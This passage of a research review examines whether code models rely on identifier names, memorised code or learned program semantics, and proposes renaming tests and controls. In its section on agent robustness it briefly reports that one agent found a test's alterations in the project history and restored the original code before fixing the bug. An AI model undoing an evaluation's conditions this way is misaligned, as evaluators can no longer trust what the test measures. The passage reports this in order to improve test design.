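They scored each successful solution by dividing the number of added lines it shared with the reference by the number of distinct lines across both. A ten-line solution that shared five lines with a ten-line reference would score 5/15, or 0.33, and an exact copy would score 1. On reorganising tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.51 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.35. On test-writing tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 averaged between 0.08 and 0.11.

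Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the agents wrote their solutions independently, though they add that this doesn't rule out contamination. The scores for reorganising tasks are fairly high, since 0.51 means that about two thirds of the lines match if both solutions have the same length. But reorganising code often means moving existing lines, so two programmers working separately would also produce many of the same lines. The low scores for tests are more convincing evidence of independent work, because the agent has to write most of that code itself.

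An average can also hide a few copies. If one solution in ten were an exact copy and the rest averaged 0.46, the overall average would still be about 0.51. The comparison also detects only similar text. Meeus and colleagues found that text comparison missed most of the functions whose behaviour a model had memorised. Nor can it show whether an agent was already familiar with a project's structure. The results from SWE Atlas therefore don't contradict those from SchrodingerRepo, which concern other tasks and possibly another kind of memory.

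Newer models show much stronger signs of verbatim recall. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written specification and an empty folder, and asked them to build a complete program. Each of the 186 tasks was based on a public repository. The agents had no internet access and could not see the original code. The researchers then measured what share of the 12-token sequences in an agent's code also occurred in the original. The table shows six of the 13 models.

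| Model (all 2026) | Highest overlap in any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 0 | 0 |

Some overlap is unavoidable, but eight of the 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, never exceeded 34 per cent, so an overlap of 98 per cent almost certainly comes from memorised code. Claude Opus 4.6 also stayed low, which agrees with its SWE Atlas result. It had evidently memorised two short Django fixes in Song's experiment, but there is no sign that it reproduced whole projects.

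Recall did not clearly help the models succeed. On tasks with more than 50 per cent overlap, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 9.6 percentage points more often than on its other tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 5.3 points more often and Claude Fable 5 0.6 points less often. With only 24 to 30 high-overlap tasks per model, all three differences could be due to chance. The two groups of tasks may also differ in difficulty. A task counts as a success only if the program passes every test, so remembering most of a project is not enough if the rest contains a mistake.

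These results don't show what triggered the recall. The specification had to include the names of the functions and classes that the tests call, so the prompt probably contained many of the original names, along with a detailed description of what the program should do. Ding and colleagues did not change the names. Someone could rename them consistently in the specification and the tests, then restore the originals before measuring overlap. A large drop in overlap would be direct evidence that familiar names help current models retrieve memorised code.

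## What models learn about program structure beyond names

Memorised code helps a model only with programs that resemble something in its training data. If a model correctly predicts the output of a new program with uninformative names, it must be using some knowledge of what code does.

### Programs nobody had written before

Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, tested ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025 on execution prediction. GPT-4o wrote one set of programs, 112 common list functions such as binary search, with descriptive names. The researchers also made 100 programs of up to 24 lines by randomly combining list operations, with names like `f1`, `a1` and `v1`. So many combinations are possible that these programs are unlikely to have been in any model's training data.

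They also made an altered version of each program, with one small change that led to a different output. For example, a function that adds up a list might become this:

```python
def total(numbers):
    result = 0
    for n in numbers:
        result = result - n
    return result
```

For the list [3, 8, 5], the original function returns 16 and the altered version returns −16. A model that answers 16 for the altered version has given the original function's output, an error Yang and colleagues call reversion. The table shows percentages for six of the models. The reversion figures exclude programs that return true or false, where chance matches are common.

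| Model | Common functions, original | Common functions, altered | Reversion on altered functions | Random programs, original | Random programs, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B (2023) | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (2024) | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
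| QwQ 32B (2025) | 100.0 | 95.7 | 3.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 |

DeepSeek-Coder gave the original function's output for more than half of the altered functions. The altered functions kept their names, so the model may have followed the name, the familiar shape of the code or a memory of similar functions. The last three models, which are reasoning models, almost never made this mistake. They also predicted the outputs of the random programs almost perfectly, although the names in those programs were no help. Yang and colleagues asked the older models to reason step by step too, so writing out the steps cannot by itself explain the improvement.

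Familiarity still influenced the reasoning models' confidence. When the researchers showed them both versions of a common function and asked them to pick the one they were more confident about, the models chose the original at least 95 per cent of the time. With the random programs, they chose it about half the time. They nearly always predicted the output correctly whichever version they picked.

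Code published after a model's training can still resemble its training data, because programmers solve new problems with old patterns. On contest solutions from after the models' training, GPT-4o predicted 89.4 per cent of outputs correctly, but only 79.6 per cent after the small changes. The o3-mini model scored above 99 per cent with and without the changes.

The programs in this study were short and used Python's operators in the usual way. In the C\* experiments, o3-mini was right only 41 per cent of the time when familiar operators swapped meanings. It had evidently learned Python's ordinary rules well enough to apply them to new programs, but was much worse at applying altered rules. Gemini 3 Pro's scores stayed steady when identifiers in CRUXEval programs were renamed, which is also consistent with learned semantics, though it may have memorised that benchmark.

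### How a small model follows a variable

To predict a program's output, a model has to connect each variable with its current value. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small model from scratch on this one task, so that they could observe how it learned. Each program had 16 assignments and a final line asking for the value of one variable. This is a shortened example:

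```
d = 7
e = d
a = 3
b = a
f = e
c = b
#c:
```

The correct answer is 3, because `c` takes its value from `b`, `b` from `a`, and `a` is 3. The lines with `d`, `e` and `f` are distractors. Variables were single letters and values were single digits. The model had 37.8 million parameters, trained on 450,000 programs, and had to follow chains of one to four assignments. The table shows how its behaviour changed.

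| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour | Likely answer in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Guesses a digit | Any digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Up to 56% | Often gives the number on the first or second line | 7 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | From 56% to over 99.9% | Follows the chain | 3 |

The rule about the first lines worked more than half the time because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. Five more training runs with different random starting points went through the same stages.

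In a separate run, Wu and colleagues withheld 10 per cent of the possible pairs of letters and digits from training, and the model learned to handle them just as well, so memorised pairs cannot explain the final accuracy. The main model could also follow chains of up to 13 assignments, as long as the answer was not on the first two lines.

The model is a Transformer, the type of network that most current language models use. It keeps a list of numbers for every token and updates these lists in 12 successive layers. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

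In the example, the value 3 starts at the end of the line `a = 3`. An attention head copies it to the `a` in `b = a`, and a head in a later layer copies it from there to the `b` in `c = b`. The value then moves to the `c` in the question, and heads in the last layer move it to the colon, where the model gives its answer. Most of the copying along the chain happens in layers 6 to 9. One head in layer 8 works on both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reuses a general operation instead of learning each step separately.

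This method uses names only as labels. The `a` in `b = a` has to match the `a` in `a = 3`, but any other letter would work just as well if it replaced both.

Wu and colleagues confirmed the route with interventions. They ran the model on a program and on a copy with a different starting number, such as 5 instead of 3. They then copied the model's internal numbers from one place in the second run into the same place in the first. If the answer changed from 3 to 5, that place must have carried the value.

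They also found that the model stored digits and variable names in largely separate parts of its internal lists. Swapping only the part for digits between two programs changed the answer as expected in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping only the part for names did so in 87 per cent. In the longest chains, which had four assignments, the researchers lost track of the value partway along, although the model still answered correctly.

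### Reading a program's state from a model

Another way to look for learned semantics is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a particular fact from a model's internal numbers. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a language model on programs that move a robot around a grid. Before each program, the training text showed examples of the grid at the start and at the end, but never the states in between. They used a probe to predict these intermediate states, such as the direction the robot was facing, while the model wrote a program. The probe became more accurate as the language model's training progressed.

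A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has computed the state. The model might only store the instructions so far, and the probe might learn to calculate the robot's direction from them. To test for this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions meant, so that an instruction to turn might now mean a step forward. They calculated the resulting states and trained new probes to read them from the same internal numbers.

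The new probes learned the new meanings less well than the original probe learned the normal ones, which suggests that the language model's internal numbers already reflected what the instructions normally do. If the original probe had been interpreting the instructions itself, a new probe should have learned the new meanings about as well.

Wu and colleagues had much less success with a probe. They tried to read the values of all 26 variables from the model's activations at the line break after each line of a program. At the best layer, the probe gave the right value for only 31 per cent of the variables that had a value, and the complete set of values for 9 per cent of program states. They conclude that the model tracks only what it needs.

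But the question comes last, so the model processes the earlier lines without information about which variables it will need. More likely, it stores each value at the line where the variable receives it, as the interventions indicate, and the probe failed because it tested for all the values in one place. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the information.

### Why following references takes longer to learn

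Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose a theory of why models learn to follow references late and often suddenly. They use "syntax" to mean common tokens such as `=` and `;`, not identifiers. These tokens dominate the early updates to the model because they occur everywhere and follow simple local patterns. Attention heads then attend mostly to them and very little to the token that a variable refers to.

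An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. When a punctuation mark has by far the highest score, the weight of the token that the head should be looking at is roughly:

weight ≈ e^−(score of the punctuation mark − score of the right token)

The update to the right token's score is proportional to this weight. If its score is 5 lower, the weight is e^−5, or about 0.7 per cent, so training hardly corrects the error. Once the model predicts punctuation well, the updates from punctuation shrink and the head's attention can shift. The right token's weight then grows, which makes the next updates to its score larger, so the ability can appear quickly after a long delay.

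Zhao and Du tested this on very small models. The models learned to follow variables sooner when the researchers blocked the updates from syntax tokens or removed such tokens from the programs, and later when the researchers added noise to the updates for variables. However, all reported runs used the same random seed.

They also looked for the same pattern in Pythia-160M, an open language model from 2023 with saved copies from many stages of training. Their measure of how well the model's attention matched the references in a program stayed near zero at first, jumped briefly, and then rose steadily from step 20,000 of 143,000. The paper defines this measure in two ways, from the updates to the model and from its weights, so it is unclear exactly what the curve represents. The theory also does not obviously explain the delay in Wu and colleagues' experiment, where the model was relying on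 a rule about line positions rather than attending to punctuation.

### Signs of the same mechanism in larger models

Zhao and Du then examined two ordinary models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They measured how strongly each attention head attended from a variable's use back to its definition. A few heads did this far more than the rest. They switched off the top eight and had the models fill in a missing variable name in real code. As a control, they switched off eight random heads instead. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

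| Model and language | All heads on | Top eight off | Random eight off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Python | 33.5 | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, JavaScript | 30.4 | 27.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 89.0 | 85.3 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 86.1 | 82.1 | 86.2 |

Switching off the top eight heads lowered the score by 3 to 4 points more than switching off random ones, so these heads contribute. But Qwen still filled in more than 80 per cent of the names without them. Other heads may do the same work, or the model may often predict the name from nearby code. The test also kept the code's original names, so it doesn't show whether the heads work equally well with unfamiliar ones.

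Extra training that increased these heads' attention to the right definition raised Qwen's Python score from 89.0 to 90.9, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 89.3. When Zhao and Du applied this training in one language and tested in the other, both models improved by 0.2 to 0.8 points. This is weak evidence that the heads' function is not specific to one language.

Zhao and Du also report a "binding subspace" in Qwen, a part of the model's internal numbers that separates variables from one another. They recorded these numbers wherever one of 26 single-letter variables occurred in 1,000 random programs. A probe selected the 30 dimensions that best distinguished the variables, and a two-dimensional map of those dimensions showed a separate cluster for each letter.

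This is weaker evidence of binding than it may seem. The model had just read the letter at that position, so its internal numbers could encode the letter without encoding anything about the variable's value. Wu and colleagues instead looked for the variable's name on the other side of the assignment, where it would be present only if the model had moved it there, and confirmed its role by changing it.

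Wu and colleagues also cite earlier evidence from larger models. Davies and colleagues (2023) traced LLaMA-13B's retrieval of variables' values to nine attention heads and one other component. Feng and Steinhardt (2024) found that all sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models mark things that belong together, such as a person and an attribute, with matching internal signals. These signals still worked when transferred from one task to another.

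### Recovering names from structure

A model that can work out what code does should often be able to suggest suitable names when the original ones are missing. *More Context, Mixed Results* tests this on 175,864 Java methods from 51 projects. Three tools replaced the names of the projects' classes, methods and fields (variables that belong to an object or class) with short, meaningless ones, so the total counts most methods three times. The models received a method from the renamed code, a list of the identifiers to restore and, in some tests, surrounding code.

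The table shows how often the models recovered the exact original name, and how closely the words in their suggestions matched those in the original, on a scale up to 100. The wider context is the rest of the class and the methods that call the given method or are called by it.

| Model | Exact, method only | Exact, wider context | Word match, method only | Word match, wider context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
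| OLMo 3.1 32B (2025) | 4.6 | 6.5 | 16.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 5.7 | 8.4 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (July 2026) | 9.9 | 16.4 | 24.8 | 34.6 |

Exact recovery is a strict test because a method can have several good names. In one example, Qwen suggested `getResource` where the programmer had written `getURL`. DeepSeek scored 60.4 out of 100 on a more lenient measure based on similarity of meaning, but an older tool that recovered no names scored 44.6, so the measure overstates performance.

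Field names were the easiest to recover. When given code retrieved from the rest of the project, DeepSeek exactly restored 32.9 per cent of field names, 13.3 per cent of class names and 10.4 per cent of method names. A method often shows how it uses a field, but it may contain little about the concept a class name refers to.

The released DOBF model recovered only 1.1 per cent of names here, compared with 41.8 per cent in its own hardest test. The earlier test included local variables and parameters, which often have short, conventional names, while this one covered only classes, methods and fields.

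The models did not have to rely on structure alone, because names from outside libraries stayed in place. Qwen correctly named one method `isReadable`, but that method's code called the standard Java method `canRead`, which strongly hints at the name. Text inside the programs also stayed readable, but it seems to have mattered little. In a test with 100 methods, encrypting this text changed OLMo's and Qwen's scores for similar meaning by less than half a point. Rewriting the order in which the code runs, without changing what it does, lowered the scores by 1.7 and 2.6 points. The models therefore seem to have used structure to some extent, though the sample is small.

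A model could also produce a correct name from memory, so the researchers chose projects created between August 2025 and June 2026, after OLMo's training data ended and after Qwen's release. OLMo's developers have published its training data, so the researchers also searched it for exact copies of the projects' files and methods, ignoring differences in formatting. They counted a matching method as contamination if it had at least 50 tokens and occurred in fewer than 100 training documents, since matches on very short or common methods are weak evidence.

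The researchers searched OLMo's training data for exact copies of the test code. They found no copied files but removed 673 copied methods across the three versions of the dataset, about 0.4 per cent of the total. Because of this check, OLMo's results are the best evidence that models can infer some names without having memorised the code. An exact search still misses reworded code, and Meeus and colleagues found that models can memorise what a function does from reworded copies too. The researchers could not run the same search for Qwen or DeepSeek. DeepSeek scored highest, but some of the projects may be old enough to have been in its training data.

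In an earlier study, *The Code Barrier*, Nikiema, Samhi and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models renamed solutions to 250 Java problems and asked for readable versions that worked the same way. The models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, all date from early 2025 or before. The best models' versions passed the tests about 90 per cent of the time, but a model could pass by returning the code unchanged, since renaming had not broken it. When Nikiema and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's descriptions of the rewritten and original code, the average success rate was only 22.7 per cent.

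The study also reports that renaming lowered the accuracy of descriptions by 18.6 points on average and by 7.3 points for GPT-4o. According to the paper, each model described the original code directly, but the models first rewrote the renamed code and GPT-4o then described the result. Part of the drop may come from this extra step. The problems had been public for years, and the study did not check whether they were in the models' training data.

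### What small models can show

The variable-binding experiment shows that a Transformer can learn to follow references from next-token training alone, without built-in rules for variables. It doesn't show that every large model learns to do so in the same way. Wu and colleagues trained their model only on assignments with single letters and digits. The programs had no loops, function calls or values that change, and the variable names carried no information about the answer.

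In early experiments with fewer distractors and shorter chains, models solved the task with simple rules and did not learn to follow variables. Wu and colleagues then redesigned the programs so that such rules would often fail. Training on public code also encourages models to follow references, because a model that cannot tell which variable a line refers to will make many wrong predictions. However, relying on names rarely leads to wrong predictions in public code.

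Results from small models are most useful for showing what models can learn and what to look for in larger ones. Attention heads in Llama and Qwen suggest that these larger models have something similar, but the experiments on them show much less about how the models use it.

### Why both can exist in one model

A model can keep its earlier shortcuts after it learns a general method. Wu and colleagues' model kept its rule about the first line even after it could follow chains almost perfectly. If the answer was on that line, an attention head in an early layer usually copied the number to the end of the program without following the chain.

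This worked well on programs of the usual length. On much shorter or longer programs, accuracy dropped sharply if the answer was on the first line but stayed high if it came later. The model had a general method that could probably have found the right answer, but it kept using the shortcut in cases where that had worked in training.

Names could remain influential in larger models because they nearly always fit the code. The reasoning models that Yang and colleagues tested preferred familiar functions but still predicted the altered ones correctly, so a strong enough reading of the code can override this preference.

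A model can follow references to work out which value a variable holds, and use the variable's name to guess what the value is for. In `total_cost`, a model could correctly trace `total` from 3 to 8 for the list [3, 8, 5] and predict that the function returns 8. It might still summarise the function as adding up the prices, which would give 16.

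## Which tests separate name reliance from learned semantics

The same model can use names as evidence, recall memorised code and follow what code does, so a single test score rarely shows what produced its answers. Several tests together can show more. This table gives the expected results for a model that relied on only one of the three, assuming that the questions are about what the code does and that the model can see all of the code.

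| Test | Names as evidence | Memorised data | Learned semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | Loss, because a clue is missing | Loss on code from training, none on new code | No loss |
| Misleading names | Larger loss, with answers moving towards what the names suggest | Loss on code from training, but not towards the new names | No loss |
| New inputs with old names | No loss | Loss, sometimes with the old output | No loss |
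| Code newer than the model | Renaming hurts as much as on old code | Low scores whatever the names | Same scores as on equally hard old code |
| Questions that local code settles | Little effect if the model weighs names sensibly | Right only if the model has seen the item | No effect |

A model that does worse with neutral names may have lost evidence about what the code does, or a cue for recalling memorised code. Misleading names help more to separate these explanations if researchers examine the content of the wrong answers. Both kinds of renaming remove the original names, so a model that had only lost a recall cue should do about equally badly with either. In Face/Off's donor test, misleading names hurt performance far more than neutral ones and pulled answers towards the donor's description, which is expected only if the model uses names as evidence. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive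 LLM Deobfuscation* cites a similar finding that misleading names hurt CodeBERT-type models more than random strings did.

The clearest sign of memorisation is a model giving the old output for a new input, because neither the names nor the code suggests that output. The best evidence of learned semantics is correct answers about new programs with neutral or misleading names. Testing on new code alone is not enough, because the code usually has helpful names and may come from a project in the model's training data, as with the newer tasks used to test SchrodingerRepo.

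When local code is enough to answer a question, as in the type-inference control, a small effect from changing names is consistent with both learned semantics and sensible use of names. These explanations are compatible, since a model has to interpret the code before it can weigh the code against a name. A large effect on such questions would mean that the model relies too much on names or interprets even simple code poorly.

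### The invariance condition

Let P be a program, r a consistent renaming and q a question whose answer does not depend on names. If M(P, q) is the model's answer, it should satisfy:

M(r(P), q) = M(P, q)

For example, `largest` and `total_cost` differ only in the names they use, so a model should give the same answer when asked what each returns for [3, 8, 5]. If the answer contains a name, that name should change with the code. When asked which variable holds the result, the model should answer `best` for the first function and `total` for the second.

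The condition tests only whether a model's answers are consistent. A model that answered 0 to every question would satisfy it, so researchers also have to measure accuracy. They have to compare answers program by program as well, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) changed only the style of names, for example from `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`, and had nine open models from 2023 and 2024 fix, summarise or translate the code. None of the six style changes moved the models' average accuracy by as much as 1 point, but in 9.3 per cent of the affected cases, a right answer became wrong or a wrong one became right. The models used greedy decoding, so the changed results were not random variation between runs.

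Summarising a program's purpose fails the condition, as two short functions show:

```python
def area(width, height):
    return width * height

def wages(hours, rate):
    return hours * rate
```

A function that computes an area and one that computes wages can be identical except for their names. A model whose summaries stayed the same after renaming would have to describe both in the same words. It could say that they multiply two numbers, which leaves out the purpose, or it could mention areas or wages and be wrong about one of them. A good summary of purpose therefore has to depend on names, and a worse summary after renaming is not in itself a fault.

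### What else renaming changes

In *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues found that replacing names with look-alike strings hurt DeepSeek V3's predictions of class outputs far more than replacing them with misleading names. This result doesn't follow from any of the three explanations. Renaming has effects other than changing what names mean, and tests need a separate control for each.

Unfamiliar names often split into more tokens, or into less meaningful ones. Llama 3's tokenizer splits `sortedLst` into `sorted`, `L` and `st`, but splits `sorted_lst` into `sorted` and `_lst`. Li and colleagues tested three model families. In the largest model of each, 6.6 to 8.1 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong when every name still split the same way, and 10.6 to 11.2 per cent did when at least one name split differently. Programs with many names are more likely to be in the second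 group, so part of the difference may come from the number of changes. To control for splitting, researchers can choose new names with as many tokens as the old ones, and add a version of each program that changes the spelling of names but keeps their words.

Scrambled names that differ in only a couple of letters make variables very hard to tell apart. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) describes this problem in research on human programmers, where one experiment used a letter cipher that turned `countSameCharsAtSamePosition` into `ecoamKayiEoaikAmKayiEckqmqca`. Feitelson recommends naming variables with consecutive letters of the alphabet, or with words for their technical role, such as `num1` and `num2` instead of `base` and `exponent`. The first letter of the original name is a poor choice because it may still reveal the meaning.

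Renamed code is also unusual, since few programmers write `func0` and `var1`. Li and colleagues tested unusual code with its names intact. Empty brackets written as `( )` are about 700 times rarer than `()` in Java code on GitHub, and using them lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. Rarity doesn't fully explain the drop, though, since a space between a closing bracket and a full stop is rarer still relative to the usual form and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

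In a control, Shen and colleagues inserted useless lines into code but kept its original names. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at matching code to descriptions fell from 78.3 to 64.0 per cent, a larger drop than neutral names caused, while the three other models lost less than 1 point. A fair test therefore needs a version with the original names and some other odd but harmless change. It also needs a version with different names that fit equally well, such as `maximum` for `largest`, to show the effect of changing names without changing the information in them.

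Finally, renaming can change what a program does. Python lets a caller name the parameters, as in `area(width=3, height=2)`. If someone renames `width` in the function but misses this call in another file, the program stops with an error. Programs can also look up variables by name while running, which is called reflection. The expression `locals()["total"]` fails once `total` has another name. Renaming can also break a program's connection to outside code, such as a web framework that runs a method only if its name is `get`.

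Such mistakes are common in research code. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 28 publications that had rewritten programs in ways meant to preserve their behaviour, 25 of them by renaming variables. They implemented 39 of the rewrites from four of these publications, checked up to 20 rewritten functions for each, and found that 23 of the 39 changed behaviour. Not all 39 were renamings, so the result doesn't give an error rate for renaming, but it is a good reason to check every renamed copy. Researchers can rename only names whose uses are all visible to them, compare the syntax trees of the original and the copy, and run both on the same tests.

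### Why one renamed copy is too few

A single set of new names may happen to be unusually confusing or helpful. The model's answers also vary from run to run, so a failure after renaming might have happened anyway. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed their study of coding agents, *A Jagged Frontier*, to address both problems. For each of 54 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, they ran an agent 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 altered copies.

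They chose 20 copies with one run each, rather than fewer copies with more runs, because of a formula for the variance of the estimated success rate:

variance = (K × σ² + ν) / R

Suppose, with invented values, that the variance in difficulty between altered copies is 0.04 and the average variance between runs on the same copy is 0.21. If 20 copies are run once each, the variance of the average score is (0.04 + 0.21)/20 = 0.0125, which means a typical error of about 11 percentage points. If one copy is run 20 times, the variance is 0.04 + 0.21/20 = 0.0505 and the typical error doubles to about 22 points, because repeated runs on one copy can't show whether that copy is typical.

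Each copy combined three of 14 kinds of change, such as swapping the branches of an `if` statement or inserting code that never runs. Only one of the 14 involved renaming, and it replaced the names of some local variables with synonyms where possible. The study is therefore better evidence about how to test agents than about their reliance on names.

Mahmud and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) and three models from 2026, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B. Each ran in mini-SWE agent and the more elaborate OpenCode, two agent designs that give a model its tools and manage its steps. With two benchmarks, this made 16 combinations. The changes lowered the success rate in 13 of them, and the loss was statistically significant in six. The largest average loss was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three of the 26 problems accounted for about two thirds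 of it.

The models' order by robustness depended on the agent design. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent, the smallest loss of the four models, but 5.5 points in OpenCode, the largest. MiniMax lost 2.7 points in mini-SWE agent but only 0.5 in OpenCode. The order by success rate hardly changed after the alterations, so an ordinary leaderboard would not have shown these differences in robustness. Some of the changes in order are probably due to chance, because most of the losses were small and ten of the 16 were not statistically significant, but a result from one agent design is still weak evidence about the model itself.

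Agents can also undo a test's alterations. In one case, MiniMax found them in the project's history and restored the original code before fixing the bug. An agent that did this to renamed code would seem unaffected by the new names, so researchers should remove the old version from the history. Effort is also worth recording, because among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the alterations raised costs in all eight combinations, by 4.0 to 22.9 per cent.

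### What standard to hold models to

A Python interpreter meets the invariance condition for ordinary local variables, but people don't always meet it, so it helps to compare models with human readers. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) describes the student experiment that *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* later repeated with models. Students had to predict the code's output, because this requires understanding the code correctly and avoids the ambiguity of judging summaries. The experiment used versions with original, neutral and misleading names, one with the instructions in scrambled order, and one that combined scrambling with renaming.

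Le and colleagues gave all five versions of each function to their seven small models from 2023 to 2025, using 21 prompts. They then used Spearman correlation to compare which tasks the students and the models found hard. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For the four reasoning models, the correlation with the students was between 0.30 and 0.47. For the two code-specialised models and the general chat model, it was between 0.02 and 0.10, and not statistically significant.

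The reasoning models therefore tended to fail where people did, but this provides little evidence about the role of names, because the correlations also cover the scrambled versions and some functions are harder than others for any reader. A high correlation also doesn't imply that a model is as capable as people. Phi-4-mini had the highest correlation, 0.47, but answered only about 4 per cent of the questions correctly.

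Le and colleagues also gave nine models their larger set of 50 tasks and looked for confident errors under misleading names, meaning wrong answers in which the model gave its own words an unusually high probability. These errors made up 5.0 per cent of responses when the new names were close in meaning to the old ones and the model showed little uncertainty about them. When the new names were far in meaning from the old ones and the model's uncertainty was concentrated on them, the share was 10.0 per cent, and accuracy fell from 31.7 to 21.3 per cent. Either condition alone raised the share less and did not lower accuracy. The two shares come from 10 errors in 202 responses and 8 in 80, so the difference could be chance. The student experiment recorded accuracy and response time but apparently not confidence, so there is no human figure for comparison.

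Older research shows that names mislead programmers too, even names that were presumably chosen in good faith. Feitelson describes an experiment in which he and Avidan showed people six functions from real software libraries, either with their original variable names or with `a`, `b`, `c` and so on. For three of the functions, the original names made no significant difference to the time people needed. Several people misunderstood the code, and all of their mistakes involved the original names.

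A classic experiment by Soloway and Ehrlich set a name directly against the code. Participants had to fill in a missing comparison sign in a program much like this one:

```python
max = 1000000
for n in numbers:
    if n ? max:
        max = n
```

The right sign is `<`, because the program finds the smallest number. Only the large starting value shows this, while the name suggests `>`. Feitelson objects that the name was outright contradictory rather than just poor, and that the one clue against it was inconspicuous. The same objection applies to tests of models in which a careful programmer could easily miss the conflict.

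The standard should therefore depend on the question. If the visible code determines the answer, it is fair to expect a model to give the same answer after identifiers are renamed, even though people sometimes fail to do so. This is especially true of models used to check code for errors or attacks. If the question is about the code's purpose, a model should use the names but disregard them when the code contradicts them. Human results help show whether a test item is reasonable.

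### A protocol that combines the controls

No published study seems to combine all of these controls. For output prediction, a combined test could work as follows:

1. Collect 50 short programs that were public well before the model's training and 50 equally difficult ones written after its release.
2. For each old program, ask about the published input and one new input. Choose the new input so that the correct output, the published output and the output suggested by the misleading names all differ. For each new program, use two new inputs.
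3. Make 20 copies of each program in each of four versions: other fitting names, neutral names, misleading names, and original names with an unusual layout. Keep the number of tokens similar and the names easy to tell apart.
4. Run every copy to confirm that it behaves like the original.
5. Ask the model once about each copy and input, and 20 times about each input to the original program. Do this once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.
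6. Give a sample of the questions to experienced programmers.

This takes 20,000 answers per setting, which is feasible for short programs. Testing agents requires much greater resources, and Mahmud and colleagues needed 2,160 agent runs for 54 problems with one model and one agent design.

The second step helps researchers tell why a model answered wrongly. Suppose `largest` is an old program with the published input [3, 8, 5], and the new input is [4, 2, 6]. For the copy renamed `total_cost`, the correct answer is still 6. A model that repeats the published output outputs 8, and one that follows the names outputs 12. A wrong answer can also match the published output by accident. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by counting how often the model answers one input of a new program with the output for the other.

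| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Many answers of 12 with misleading names, but correct answers with neutral ones | The model trusts names over code that it can read |
| Answers of 8 on old programs, which become rarer with other fitting names | Familiar names trigger recall of memorised outputs |
| Answers of 8 on old programs, whatever the names | The model has memorised outputs but does not need the names to recall them |
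| Other fitting names lower scores only for published inputs to old programs | Recall had raised the original scores |
| Neutral names lower scores on old and new programs alike, with no pattern in the errors | Names help the model to keep track of the code |
| An unusual layout lowers scores as much as neutral names do | The model is sensitive to unusual code in general |
| Correct answers to new programs in every version | The model has learned the semantics of programs like these |

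Several of these results can occur together. For example, a model might answer 12 when it responds directly and 6 when it reasons step by step. Such a model would be able to follow the code but would rely on the name when it doesn't work through the steps. Comparing old and new programs can't prove that a particular training text caused the recall, which would take a test of counterfactual memorisation.
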